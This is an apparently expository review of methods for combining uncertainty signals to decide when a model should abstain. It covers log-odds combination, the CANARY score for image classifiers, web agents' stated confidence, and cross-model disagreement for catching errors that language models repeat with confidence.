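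In a hypothetical set of 1,000 predictions, 100 are wrong. The first signal flags 60 errors and 90 correct predictions, which leaves 40 errors in 850 accepted predictions, an error rate of 4.7%. An independent second signal flags half the errors and a tenth of the correct predictions. Of the 850 accepted predictions, it flags 20 errors and 81 correct ones, which leaves 20 errors in 749, an error rate of 2.7%.

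The prior odds of an error are 100 to 900, so the prior log-odds are −2.20. An alarm from the first signal is six times as likely when there is an error as when there isn't (0.6 against 0.1), which adds 1.79. An alarm from the second is five times as likely, which adds 1.61. If both raise an alarm, the log-odds are −2.20 + 1.79 + 1.61 = 1.20. The absence of an alarm subtracts 0.81 for the first signal and 0.59 for the second.

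| First signal | Second signal | Errors | Correct | Log-odds of an error | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 30 | 9 | 1.20 | 77% |
| Alarm | Silent | 30 | 81 | −0.99 | 27% |
| Silent | Alarm | 20 | 81 | −1.40 | 20% |
| Silent | Silent | 20 | 729 | −3.60 | 2.7% |

The sum is correct only because the signals are independent. If the second signal were a copy of the first, adding 1.79 twice would give an 80% probability of an error after two alarms, when the true probability is 60 in 150, or 40%.

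A second signal that fires only where the first does would leave the same 850 accepted predictions and the same 40 errors, though it might still help a reviewer decide which of the 150 flagged predictions to look at first. Partial overlap can be nearly as bad. Suppose the second signal still flags 50 errors and 90 correct predictions in total, but the first signal also flags 45 of those 50 errors. Abstaining when either signal fires then leaves 35 errors in 764 accepted predictions. The model abstains on 86 more predictions, but its error rate only falls from 4.7% to 4.6%, even though the second signal performs as well on its own as before. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where the second of two positively dependent tests finds a smaller share of the cases that the first one missed.

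### Comparing at the same coverage

The fall in error rate from 4.7% to 2.7% overstates the benefit of the independent signal. The model answers 850 inputs with the first signal alone but only 749 with the combination, and almost any sensible score gives a lower error rate when the model answers fewer inputs. A fair comparison would lower the first signal's threshold until the model also answers only 749 inputs with that signal alone.

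| Choice of the extra 101 abstentions | Errors left in 749 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 35 | 4.7% |
| By the first score, if it catches 15 more errors | 25 | 3.3% |
| By the second signal | 20 | 2.7% |

In the middle row, the second signal prevents five errors at this coverage, not 20. If the first score alone had caught 20 more errors, the second signal would have prevented none. The random choice is the right baseline only when the first signal is a plain yes or no, which can't rank the cases any further.

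*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* makes the related point that a new medical marker should be judged by how much adding it to the old markers improves prediction, not by whether it outperforms them on its own.

AURC averages over all coverages, so it compares scores at equal coverage. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) used it to compare a combination of six warning signals with one simple confidence score, on a model that classifies Parkinsonian disorders. In the main comparison, the combination had an AURC of 0.0096 and the simple score 0.0084, so the simple score ranked errors better. The combination did better in only 3 of 15 test splits.

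This result does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the true probabilities are known. In practice, the weights for six signals have to be estimated from a limited number of errors, and inaccurate weights can outweigh the benefit of the extra information. The combination did improve the Brier score and log loss of the predicted error probabilities, so it better estimated how likely errors were, but it gave a worse order in which to abstain.

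### Four rules in use

With two yes-or-no alarms, the model can abstain on either alarm or only on both. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the shares of errors that the two signals flag, and the signals are independent given correctness, then

$$h_{\text{either}} = h_1 + (1 - h_1)h_2, \qquad h_{\text{both}} = h_1 h_2.$$

The same formulas hold for the shares of correct predictions that they flag. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives them for medical tests. The table applies these formulas to the 1,000 predictions.

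| Rule | Missed errors | False alarms | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 40 | 90 | Enough to set one threshold |
| Either alarm | 20 | 171 | Enough to set two thresholds |
| Both alarms | 70 | 9 | Enough to set two thresholds |
| Weighted sum | 20, 40 or 70 | 171, 90 or 9 | Enough to set a weight and a threshold |
| Trained classifier | 20, 40 or 70 | 171, 90 or 9 | Many labelled errors |

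The last two rules can't beat the others here, because two alarms give only four combinations and we already know the best order for them. Lowering the threshold through the log-odds table gives "both alarms" first, then the first signal alone, then "either alarm". It never gives the second signal alone, because that signal misses more errors (50) than the first for the same number of false alarms (90).

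Abstaining when either signal raises an alarm suits settings where missed errors have serious consequences, while requiring both alarms suits settings where reviewers have little time. Running the signals one after the other can also save computation. Under the either-alarm rule, the second signal needs computing only for the 850 inputs that the first did not flag, and under the both-alarms rule, only for the 150 that it did. Böttcher and colleagues note that testing in series gives the same accuracy as running both tests on everyone. This is worthwhile if the second signal is slow to compute, for example if a language model must answer each question ten times.

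Unless the two signals are independent, their separate records only loosely limit how well they could perform together. Under standard probability bounds, the either-alarm rule could catch 60 to 100 of the 100 errors, with 90 to 180 false alarms. The both-alarms rule could catch 10 to 50 errors, with up to 90 false alarms. Finding the actual figures requires measuring both signals on the same labelled predictions.

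Weighted sums become useful when the scores are graded. An input just below both thresholds passes the either-alarm rule even though both scores are suspicious, and a sum can catch it. Another graded version of the either-alarm rule is the noisy-OR,

$$u = 1 - (1 - u_1)(1 - u_2),$$

which treats the scores as probabilities of two independent causes of failure. Two scores of 0.3 give 0.51. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) used it to combine an aleatoric and an epistemic score after converting both to a common probability scale. The combination had a lower selective risk than either score alone, mainly at low and medium coverage. The usefulness of each score depended on the inputs. As the share of inputs with mismatched kinds of data rose from 25% to 75%, the AUROC of the epistemic score fell towards chance while that of the aleatoric score improved. A weight chosen for one mixture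 of inputs may therefore be wrong for another.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can combine several signals into an estimate of the error probability. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) applied logistic regression to four uncertainty signals from a 7-billion-parameter language model that solved mathematics problems. The paper's proposed signal, a measure of how widely probability spreads over whole candidate solutions, had an AUROC of 0.844 by itself on one benchmark, and all four signals together reached 0.878. But the gain depends on which signals are already in use. Adding the proposed signal to the other three raised the AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.023 across eight settings.

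A second signal can also be trained from labels. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) added a probe, trained to predict whether an answer is correct, to several entropy scores. Averaged over four language models, the combination improved AUROC on all three question sets. On biomedical questions, entropy scores alone could not bring an 8-billion-parameter model's error rate down to 15% unless the model refused nearly every question. The clearest exception was one entropy score on a set of medical questions, where neither the probe nor the combination reliably brought the actual error rate closer to its target.

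For fitting a rule that combines the two signals, the number of labelled errors usually matters more than the number of labelled predictions. If a model errs 2% of the time, 5,000 labelled predictions yield about 100 errors. With so few errors, a rule with one adjustable weight is safer than a flexible classifier.

### CANARY, a partner for softmax confidence

Shin and Kim (2026) built such a one-weight rule for image classifiers in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Their first signal is softmax confidence, the highest class probability in the network's output, which is not an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Their second signal, CANARY, comes from the network's features, the numbers the last layer uses to compute the class scores.

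Softmax confidence reduces these features (768 numbers in one of the networks) to a single number. Small changes to the features therefore affect it along only one direction and leave it unchanged along the other 767. Softmax confidence discards information, but so does any single number, and the discarded information may have nothing to do with errors. Shin and Kim call this loss only a necessary condition for a second signal to add information, and they use experiments to test whether it does.

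CANARY has four steps:

1. **Residual.** It takes the features $\phi(x)$ of correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis). For a new image it removes those directions and keeps the rest, $r(x) = (I - VV^{\top})(\phi(x) - \mu)$, where $V$ contains the directions and $\mu$ is the average feature.
2. **Distance.** It measures the distance from $r(x)$ to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. An image that the network calls a dog should resemble other dogs.
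3. **Percentiles.** It converts the distance into $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. It converts softmax confidence into a percentile $s_m$ in the same way, so that low values are suspicious for both.
4. **Weighted sum.** The final score is $S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w)\ln s_r$, and the model abstains where $S$ is lowest.

Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ using ordinary validation images. They repeatedly split the images in half, pick the weight with the best AUROC on one half, and check it on the other. They then keep $w$ fixed for all tests on altered or unusual images.

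Two invented images illustrate the effect of the weight:

| Image | $s_m$ | $s_r$ | $S$ with $w = 0.80$ | $S$ with $w = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | −1.33 | −0.72 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.87 | −0.91 |

The network is more confident about A than about B, but A looks unlike almost all other images of its predicted class. With a weight of 0.80, the model abstains on A first, and with 0.95 it abstains on B first.

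Under some assumptions, this sum is the additive log-odds rule. Each signal's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 among correct predictions. Suppose that among errors they bunch near 0, with density $(1 - a)s^{-a}$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then $\ln(1 - a) - a \ln s$. If the two signals are independent, their ratios add up to a constant minus $a_m \ln s_m + a_r \ln s_r$, which ranks inputs exactly as $S$ does with $w = a_m/(a_m + a_r)$. A signal whose percentiles don't bunch on errors gets no weight. Softmax confidence and feature distances are not independent in practice, so Shin and Kim treat the formula as a convenient ranking rule.

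### The best score alone was not the best partner

Shin and Kim compared many versions of the distance, both alone and combined with softmax confidence. Measuring the distance to training images in the predicted class, instead of to all training images, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. The class-specific distance mostly captures how clearly an image belongs to its class, which softmax confidence already measures.

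The number of removed directions also mattered more for the distance alone than for the combination. On one network, the distance alone had an AUROC of 0.766 with 256 directions removed and 0.747 with 512. The combined AUROC varied by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks, so tuning the number to improve the distance alone would have made little difference to the combined AUROC.

That result also weakens part of the paper's explanation. Shin and Kim argue that a feature score is redundant unless it first removes the main directions. Yet on Swin-B, where CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.0079, removing 512 directions instead of none changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.001. The neighbours within the predicted class seem to matter more than the residual. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the class-specific distance improved on softmax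 confidence for every network, while the distance to all images made one network's ranking worse.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) introduced SIRC, an earlier method that chose its second score for what it adds to softmax confidence. SIRC combines the two scores to separate unfamiliar inputs better while keeping the softmax ranking of familiar ones. Its feature scores do not use the predicted class. In Shin and Kim's tests, the better version of SIRC matched or beat softmax confidence in 289 of 385 test cells, but in the worst cell it lowered the AUROC by 0.039.

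### How large the gains were

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual images: 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths each, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions of objects. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 pairs of network and image set, as measured by excess AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the network's error rate. By AUROC, it did so in 379 pairs, and the largest loss was 0.0002.

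Of the 385 cells, 375 use artificial corruptions, and the five strengths of each corruption are closely related, so the cells are not independent confirmations. Their consistency still suggests that a developer can add CANARY with little risk of making the ranking worse, though the improvements were small.

| Network | AUROC of softmax confidence, ordinary images | Weight $w$ | AUROC gain, all 77 sets | AUROC gain, ImageNet-R |
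|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.0012 | 0.0062 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.0045 | 0.0146 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.0079 | 0.0191 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.0088 | 0.0280 |

A gain of 0.0088 means that in 1,000 pairs, each with one error and one correct prediction, the combination puts about nine more pairs in the right order. For ViT-B/16, the gain is less than one pair in 1,000. These measures cover the whole ranking, so they don't give the share of highly confident errors that CANARY catches.

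The gains from a second signal shrink as softmax confidence gets better, which Shin and Kim call the headroom law. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning, the one with the weaker softmax ranking gained 0.42 percentage points and the other gained 0.08. This comparison rules out differences in architecture, but the fine-tuning may have changed the features as well as the confidence. The pattern is loose among strong networks. A larger ViT with a better softmax ranking than ViT-B/16 gained 0.10 points, slightly more than the 0.08 above. *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) found a similar pattern in simulated medical data, where a new marker added less to a model that was already accurate.

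On ImageNet-R, a score called fDBD did better than CANARY on all five networks. It measures how far an image's features are from the boundaries between classes and doesn't use softmax confidence. On ViT-B/16 its AUROC was 0.856, against 0.829 for CANARY. But on some other image sets its AUROC was as much as 0.066 below that of softmax confidence. CANARY weights softmax confidence heavily, which protects it from such losses but probably also limits its gains on images where softmax confidence does badly.

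CANARY can't detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class. Such an image is likely to have high softmax confidence and lie close to its supposed neighbours, so no choice of $w$ would help. Shin and Kim suggest adding a signal from outside the features, such as one computed from the raw image.

### Five signals on long agent tasks

Combining signals did not help in a study of language model agents. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can predict early in a task that the agent will fail. Five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters searched the web to answer difficult questions from three benchmarks. Each model tried each question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt.

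At every step, Li and colleagues recorded the agent's stated confidence from 0 to 100 and four scores based on the probabilities of the words it produced. None of these is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. At the end of an attempt, stated confidence separated failures from successes with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

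Li and colleagues then trained logistic regressions and a decision-tree method on all five scores together. None of these classifiers beat stated confidence alone at any stage. All five scores come from the same model's output at the same step, so they may be largely redundant. A more basic problem may be that this step often has little to do with the final answer.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, agents abandoned one line of search for another in 87% of attempts, and switched an average of 8.5 times per attempt. Confidence in a search that the agent later drops can't predict much. For one model, the AUROC of stated confidence on hard questions rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it. Easy and medium questions showed the same rise, so difficulty doesn't explain it. Time might explain part of it, since the second measurement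 is also closer to the end of the attempt.

The wording of the question may matter too. In the main experiments, the prompt asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, rather than whether the final answer would be right. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, with one model on two benchmarks, and stated confidence was again a weak predictor until near the end.

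Early confidence was more informative on programming tasks, where an agent's commands change files and make it harder to start over. Halfway through these tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested, and agents switched direction less often.

In web research, acting on low confidence too early stops many attempts that would have succeeded. If a supervisor stopped every attempt with stated confidence below 80 at the halfway point, about 68% of the stopped attempts would have failed, only slightly more than the 62% of all attempts that fail. At the end of the task, 95% of attempts below the same threshold are failures, but they account for only 46% of all failures. Restarting after a finished attempt with low confidence also gave higher accuracy than interrupting attempts midway, for a similar number of steps.

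A signal from a different source did better early on. Li and colleagues had a second language model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished attempts at BrowseComp questions and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches.

| Progress | Stated confidence | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The monitor had a higher AUROC than stated confidence until the agent gave its answer. This result comes from one pair of models on one benchmark, and an AUROC of 0.68 is still too low to justify stopping many attempts. Li and colleagues did not combine the monitor with stated confidence. Halfway through an attempt, the agent's confidence adds little, so the monitor would mostly replace it. At the end, the monitor is the weaker score, but it could still add information if it flags some of the attempts that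 fail despite the agent's confidence.

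## Language models that repeat the same wrong answer

The monitor that outperformed the web agents' stated confidence was a second language model. A more common check, self-consistency, uses only the model being checked. An engineer asks it the same question several times and measures how closely the answers agree in meaning.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it gives the same answer every time and self-consistency has no variation to measure.

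Suppose the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same and 0 otherwise. The model's self-similarity, which is the expected similarity of two independent answers, is then $\sum_a p_a^2$. A model that gives the same answer 97% of the time has a self-similarity of at least 0.94, whether that answer is right or wrong. More samples give a more precise estimate of this number but do not change it.

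*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) calls this variation aleatoric because it is the randomness that remains once the model is fixed. Aleatoric uncertainty usually comes from the outcome, but a question like "What is the national animal of Greenland?" has only one right answer. Self-consistency therefore describes how one model answers, and low variation doesn't show whether another model would answer differently.

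### How common confident failures are

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for confident errors on facts that a model could recall. They asked each question six times and counted the fact as known if all six answers were correct. They then added different wording before the same question, such as a typical user's request for help. Llama-3.1-8B first answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but answered the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the new wording produced errors on 4% to 14% of known facts.

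To find the confident errors among these, Simhi and colleagues used three measures of certainty, none of which is an epistemic estimate. Two come from the probabilities of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word). The third, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and is the closest to self-consistency. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were on the certain side of it, depending on the model, the measure and the questions. These are the shares for the base version of Mistral-7B:

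| Measure of certainty | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 17.6% | 39.6% |
| Lead over the second most probable token | 18.1% | 42.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% |

The percentages are shares of the errors on known facts, and those errors are a small part of all answers. With everyday wording, Mistral got about 5% of the known facts in TriviaQA and 9% of those in Natural Questions wrong. So roughly 0.9% and 3.6% of its answers to these questions were confident failures, with confidence measured by first-token probability.

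Almost any threshold lets some errors through, so the existence of confident errors proves little. Repeated confident errors on the same facts are better evidence. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of confident errors that occurred under different wordings. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with uncertainty measured by semantic entropy, two such sets shared 18% of their combined facts, compared with 6% for random sets of errors of the same size. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that used two other wordings, put the share of confident errors at 10% to 40%. It also found that certainty on wrong answers was about as high in a 27-billion-parameter model as in a 9-billion-parameter one.

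A model can be confident in an error by one measure and not by another. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the model gave 98.8 on average, and these ratings had an AUROC of 0.47 for separating right from wrong answers. A classifier that used 15 features visible to a user, such as length and hedging words, reached only 0.55.

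Self-consistency worked much better on the same model. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers per question and made the system abstain when they disagreed too much. Their percentages for 103 factual questions correspond to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 44 | 59 |
| Accepted answers | 24 | 5 |

The check caught 54 of 59 errors but also rejected 20 correct answers. Accuracy on the accepted answers rose from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions. With only 29 accepted answers, the true error rate, estimated at about 17%, could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 36%. On questions with a false premise, such as one about something that does not exist, confident inventions fell from 57 to 2 out of 76. The check catches inventions because their details tend to change from one sample to the next, but it cannot catch an error that the model repeats.

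Failures are harder to predict in program code. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) had four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters write short programs, then ran tests to see which programs worked. They computed 17 uncertainty scores, including token probabilities, disagreement among up to ten sampled programs, and the verdict of a language model acting as judge. The best score for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. Even these figures are optimistic, because the best of the 17 scores was chosen after seeing the results and differed between combinations.

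One of their examples suggests why. Two programs were meant to check whether any two numbers in a list are close together. One compares all pairs and passes, while the other compares only neighbours in the list and fails. The two had similar average token confidence. Token probabilities measure how expected the text is, so a common way of writing a loop gets high probabilities even when it is incorrect.

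### From self-similarity to disagreement with other models

Hamidieh and colleagues imagine an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. They define a real model's epistemic uncertainty as how similar its answers are to each other minus how similar they are to the ideal model's answers. If the real model repeats an answer that the ideal model rarely gives, the first similarity is high and the second is low, so its epistemic uncertainty is high.

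Nobody has the ideal model, so Hamidieh and colleagues replace it with a pool of other language models. Write $S_{\text{self}}$ for the average similarity between two answers from the model under test (the reference model), and $S_{\text{cross}}$ for the average similarity between one of its answers and one from the pool. The three scores are

$$U_{\text{aleatoric}} = 1 - S_{\text{self}}, \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}},$$

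$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{aleatoric}} + U_{\text{epistemic}} = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}.$$

Four invented cases show how they behave:

| Case | $S_{\text{self}}$ | $S_{\text{cross}}$ | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated error, other models disagree | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Repeated error, other models share it | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Correct answer from every model | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
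| Errors that vary between samples | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

In the first row, self-consistency misses the error, but comparison with other models detects it. In the second row, the error goes undetected because every score is low, as in the third row. Replacing the ideal model with the pool is valid only if the pool's combined answers follow the true distribution. A shared error breaks that assumption, for the same reason that an ensemble's spread omits bias.

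The sum has an odd property. Self-similarity enters the aleatoric score with a minus sign and the epistemic score with a plus sign, so it cancels. What remains is plain disagreement with other models. An engineer who uses the total is therefore not really adding a second signal to self-consistency but replacing it. (In the main experiment the pool seems to include the reference model itself, which would bring back a small part of the self-similarity.)

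The epistemic score can be zero or negative even when the models' answers differ. Suppose the reference model answers "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half, while every other model always answers "Paris". The reference model's similarity to itself and its similarity to the other models are both 0.5, so the score is 0. If the reference model's split is 60 to 40, the score is $0.52 - 0.60 = -0.08$. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that a score of zero means identical answer distributions, but their proof requires an extra condition, which amounts to the reference model and the other models being equally self-consistent.

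### Ten tasks with equal numbers of samples

The main experiment used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each served in turn as the reference model on 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. Self-consistency used ten answers from the reference model. The total also used ten answers, two from each of the five models. The experiment compared answers using the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A larger Llama model judged whether the reference model's first answer was correct, and its verdicts differed from a human's in fewer than 6 of 100 checked cases.

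The table gives AURC (lower is better) and the accuracy of accepted answers at 90% coverage, both averaged over the five reference models.

| Task | AURC, self-consistency | AURC, epistemic | AURC, total | Accuracy, self-consistency | Accuracy, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.278 | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
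| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.335 | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several texts) | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.388 | 0.484 | 0.323 | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.533 | 0.602 | 0.503 | 38.0% | 39.1% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.195 | 74.4% | 74.2% |
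| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 24.4% | 25.6% |

The total had the lowest AURC on every task. The epistemic score alone was worse than self-consistency on seven of the ten tasks. On AmbigQA, its AURC of 0.456 was barely better than a random order, which would give about 0.48 at the models' average error rate.

The fourth invented case above explains much of this. When a model's answers vary, they disagree with each other as well as with other models' answers. The epistemic score subtracts the first disagreement from the second, which leaves a value close to zero even on errors that are easy to detect with self-consistency. Noise may also contribute, because the score's estimate of self-similarity came from only two answers.

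Hamidieh and colleagues also tried eight unequal weightings of the two parts. Even the best weighting for each task, chosen using the test prompts, raised the average AUROC by at most 0.025 over the plain sum. So self-consistency adds little once disagreement with other models is known.

When the models answered 90% of the prompts, the total gave higher accuracy than self-consistency on four tasks, lower accuracy on four and the same on two. When they answered 80%, the total gave higher accuracy on eight tasks and lower accuracy on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. With 100 prompts per task, refusing 10% means refusing ten, and a half-point difference in accuracy is less than one answer per model. The advantage in AURC must come mostly from lower coverages, where a repeated error near the top of the ranking raises the error rate most. A developer who plans to refuse only the lowest-ranked tenth of answers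 may see no benefit.

In a more direct test, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and looked only at the most self-consistent 5% of answers. In this group, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than correct ones. Pooling alone could produce this gap if hard tasks had both more errors and more disagreement, but wrong answers also had higher scores among the self-consistent answers within individual tasks.

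Could the gain come simply from drawing more varied samples? Two further tests suggest that separately trained models matter. Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the pool with copies of the reference model that had random noise in their weights, and the gains were smaller. On TriviaQA they also gave self-consistency up to 20 samples:

| Reference model | Self-consistency, 5 samples | Self-consistency, 20 samples | Total, 1 sample from each of 5 models |
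|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mistral | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

These AUROCs are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the total reached only 0.776 for Llama on the same task. The paper does not explain the difference. The comparison within the table is probably more reliable than the absolute values.

The total compares less favourably with other published scores than the paper's text suggests. With Mistral as the reference model, it had the highest average AUROC over eight tasks, 0.718 against 0.639 for the next best score, but it ranked first on only four of them. On GSM8K, an older sampling method called SelfCheckGPT reached 0.77, while the total reached 0.61.

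The method also worked on two larger commercial models, though less strongly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is still close to chance.

On a single graphics processor, running five models takes longer than running one, even for the same number of answers, because each model has to be loaded in turn. On TriviaQA, computing the total took 392 seconds, while self-consistency took 244. Using five processors in parallel cut the time for the total to about 78 seconds.

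### Disagreement without error

When two good summaries of an article stress different points, their embeddings differ and the total is high, although neither summary is wrong. On XSum, the total helped on average but made the ranking slightly worse for Llama and for Qwen, the most accurate model on that task. On TruthfulQA, where a question can have many acceptable answers, its average AUROC was only 0.557.

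Hamidieh and colleagues measured how often the models succeeded on the same prompts in each task. The epistemic score worked best where this overlap was high, with a correlation of 0.72 across tasks, though about ten tasks provide only rough evidence. Because the score depends on disagreement, it works only if correct answers look alike. If every model gets the easy prompts right in nearly the same words and the hard ones wrong in different ways, disagreement indicates errors. But if each model is good at different prompts, the others also disagree with the reference model's correct answers.

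The same effect can occur when a model is better than its pool. Llama was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, with 69% of answers correct. For Llama, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.727, and the total had 0.626. Relative strength can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's AUROC also fell from 0.808 to 0.713 on NQ-open, where two of the other models were more accurate. And on TriviaQA, a pool of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still improved on self-consistency for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

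Part of the problem is the similarity measure. On GSM8K the models write out their reasoning, so an embedding of the whole text reflects both its style and the final number. Comparing only the final numbers would probably help. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a network that estimates whether one answer implies the other. For Mistral, the AUROC of the total rose from 0.815 to 0.885, while the AUROC of self-consistency hardly changed.

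Neither measure seems suitable for code. In the close-numbers example, the correct and faulty programs differ by a few characters, while two correct programs can look entirely different. Running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs would be a better test of agreement.

### When to consult a second model

Asking other models about every answer takes a lot of compute, so some methods do it selectively. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, *Verify When Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) proposes consulting a second model only when self-consistency is intermediate, and treating answers with low variation as reliable. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this skips the errors that a model repeats.

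Both positions can be right, depending on the budget. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, sorted into groups by how much the model's samples vary, a second model disagrees with 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones in each group.

| Variation | Answers | Wrong | Errors caught by consulting | False alarms | Errors caught per 100 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 60 | 42 | 108 | 7 |
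| Intermediate | 300 | 120 | 84 | 36 | 28 |
| High | 100 | 80 | abstain without consulting | | |

If consultations are limited, they should go to the intermediate group first, where each catches four times as many errors as in the low group. Consulting only on the intermediate group leaves 780 accepted answers with 96 errors, including 60 confident failures. Consulting on the low group as well leaves 630 accepted answers with 54 errors.

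The two rules should be compared at the same coverage. The selective rule can also be cut to 630 answers by dropping 150 of the intermediate answers that passed the check, which removes about 30 errors and leaves 66. Consulting the second model everywhere still does better, because low-variation answers that it disputes are wrong 28% of the time, compared with 20% for intermediate answers that it confirms. If the error rate in the low-variation group were 3% instead of 10%, disputed answers in that group would be wrong only about 10% of the time, and the selective rule would do better.

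The dispute therefore depends on how many low-variation answers are wrong and how well a second model distinguishes them from the right ones. Hamidieh and colleagues report that the epistemic score separates right from wrong best when variation is low, and less well as it increases. This supports consulting a second model on confident answers, but it does not show that consulting is less useful when variation is moderate, because the epistemic score subtracts the variation and so gets weaker there by construction. Settling the dispute would require comparing the two rules with the same number of consultations and the same coverage.

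### How often models share an error

The argument above depends on how often the situation in the second row of the table of invented cases occurs. The seven medical systems that all missed one fracture show that it can happen. The most useful data on how often it happens come from Simhi and colleagues, who compared pairs of models on facts that both knew. Both models made errors on 9% to 16% of the facts that at least one of them got wrong.

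An overlap of 9% to 16% is more than chance would produce. If the two models err equally often, it means that the second model also errs on 17% to 28% of the facts the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would equal the second model's ordinary error rate, which was 4% to 14%. Errors on known facts are thus partly shared, but most of the time the other model gets the fact right and a comparison would reveal the problem.

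The overlap is much larger for facts the models lack. Each model gave no correct answer in six attempts to about 30% of the TriviaQA questions and more than 60% of those in Natural Questions. The reported similarity of the models' knowledge implies that when one model lacked an answer, another also lacked it about 80% of the time on TriviaQA and almost 90% of the time on Natural Questions.

Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers, and comparing them then catches the error. Neither HACK nor the experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. Hamidieh and colleagues say they examine pools of models that fail together, but their analysis measures the overlap of correct answers.

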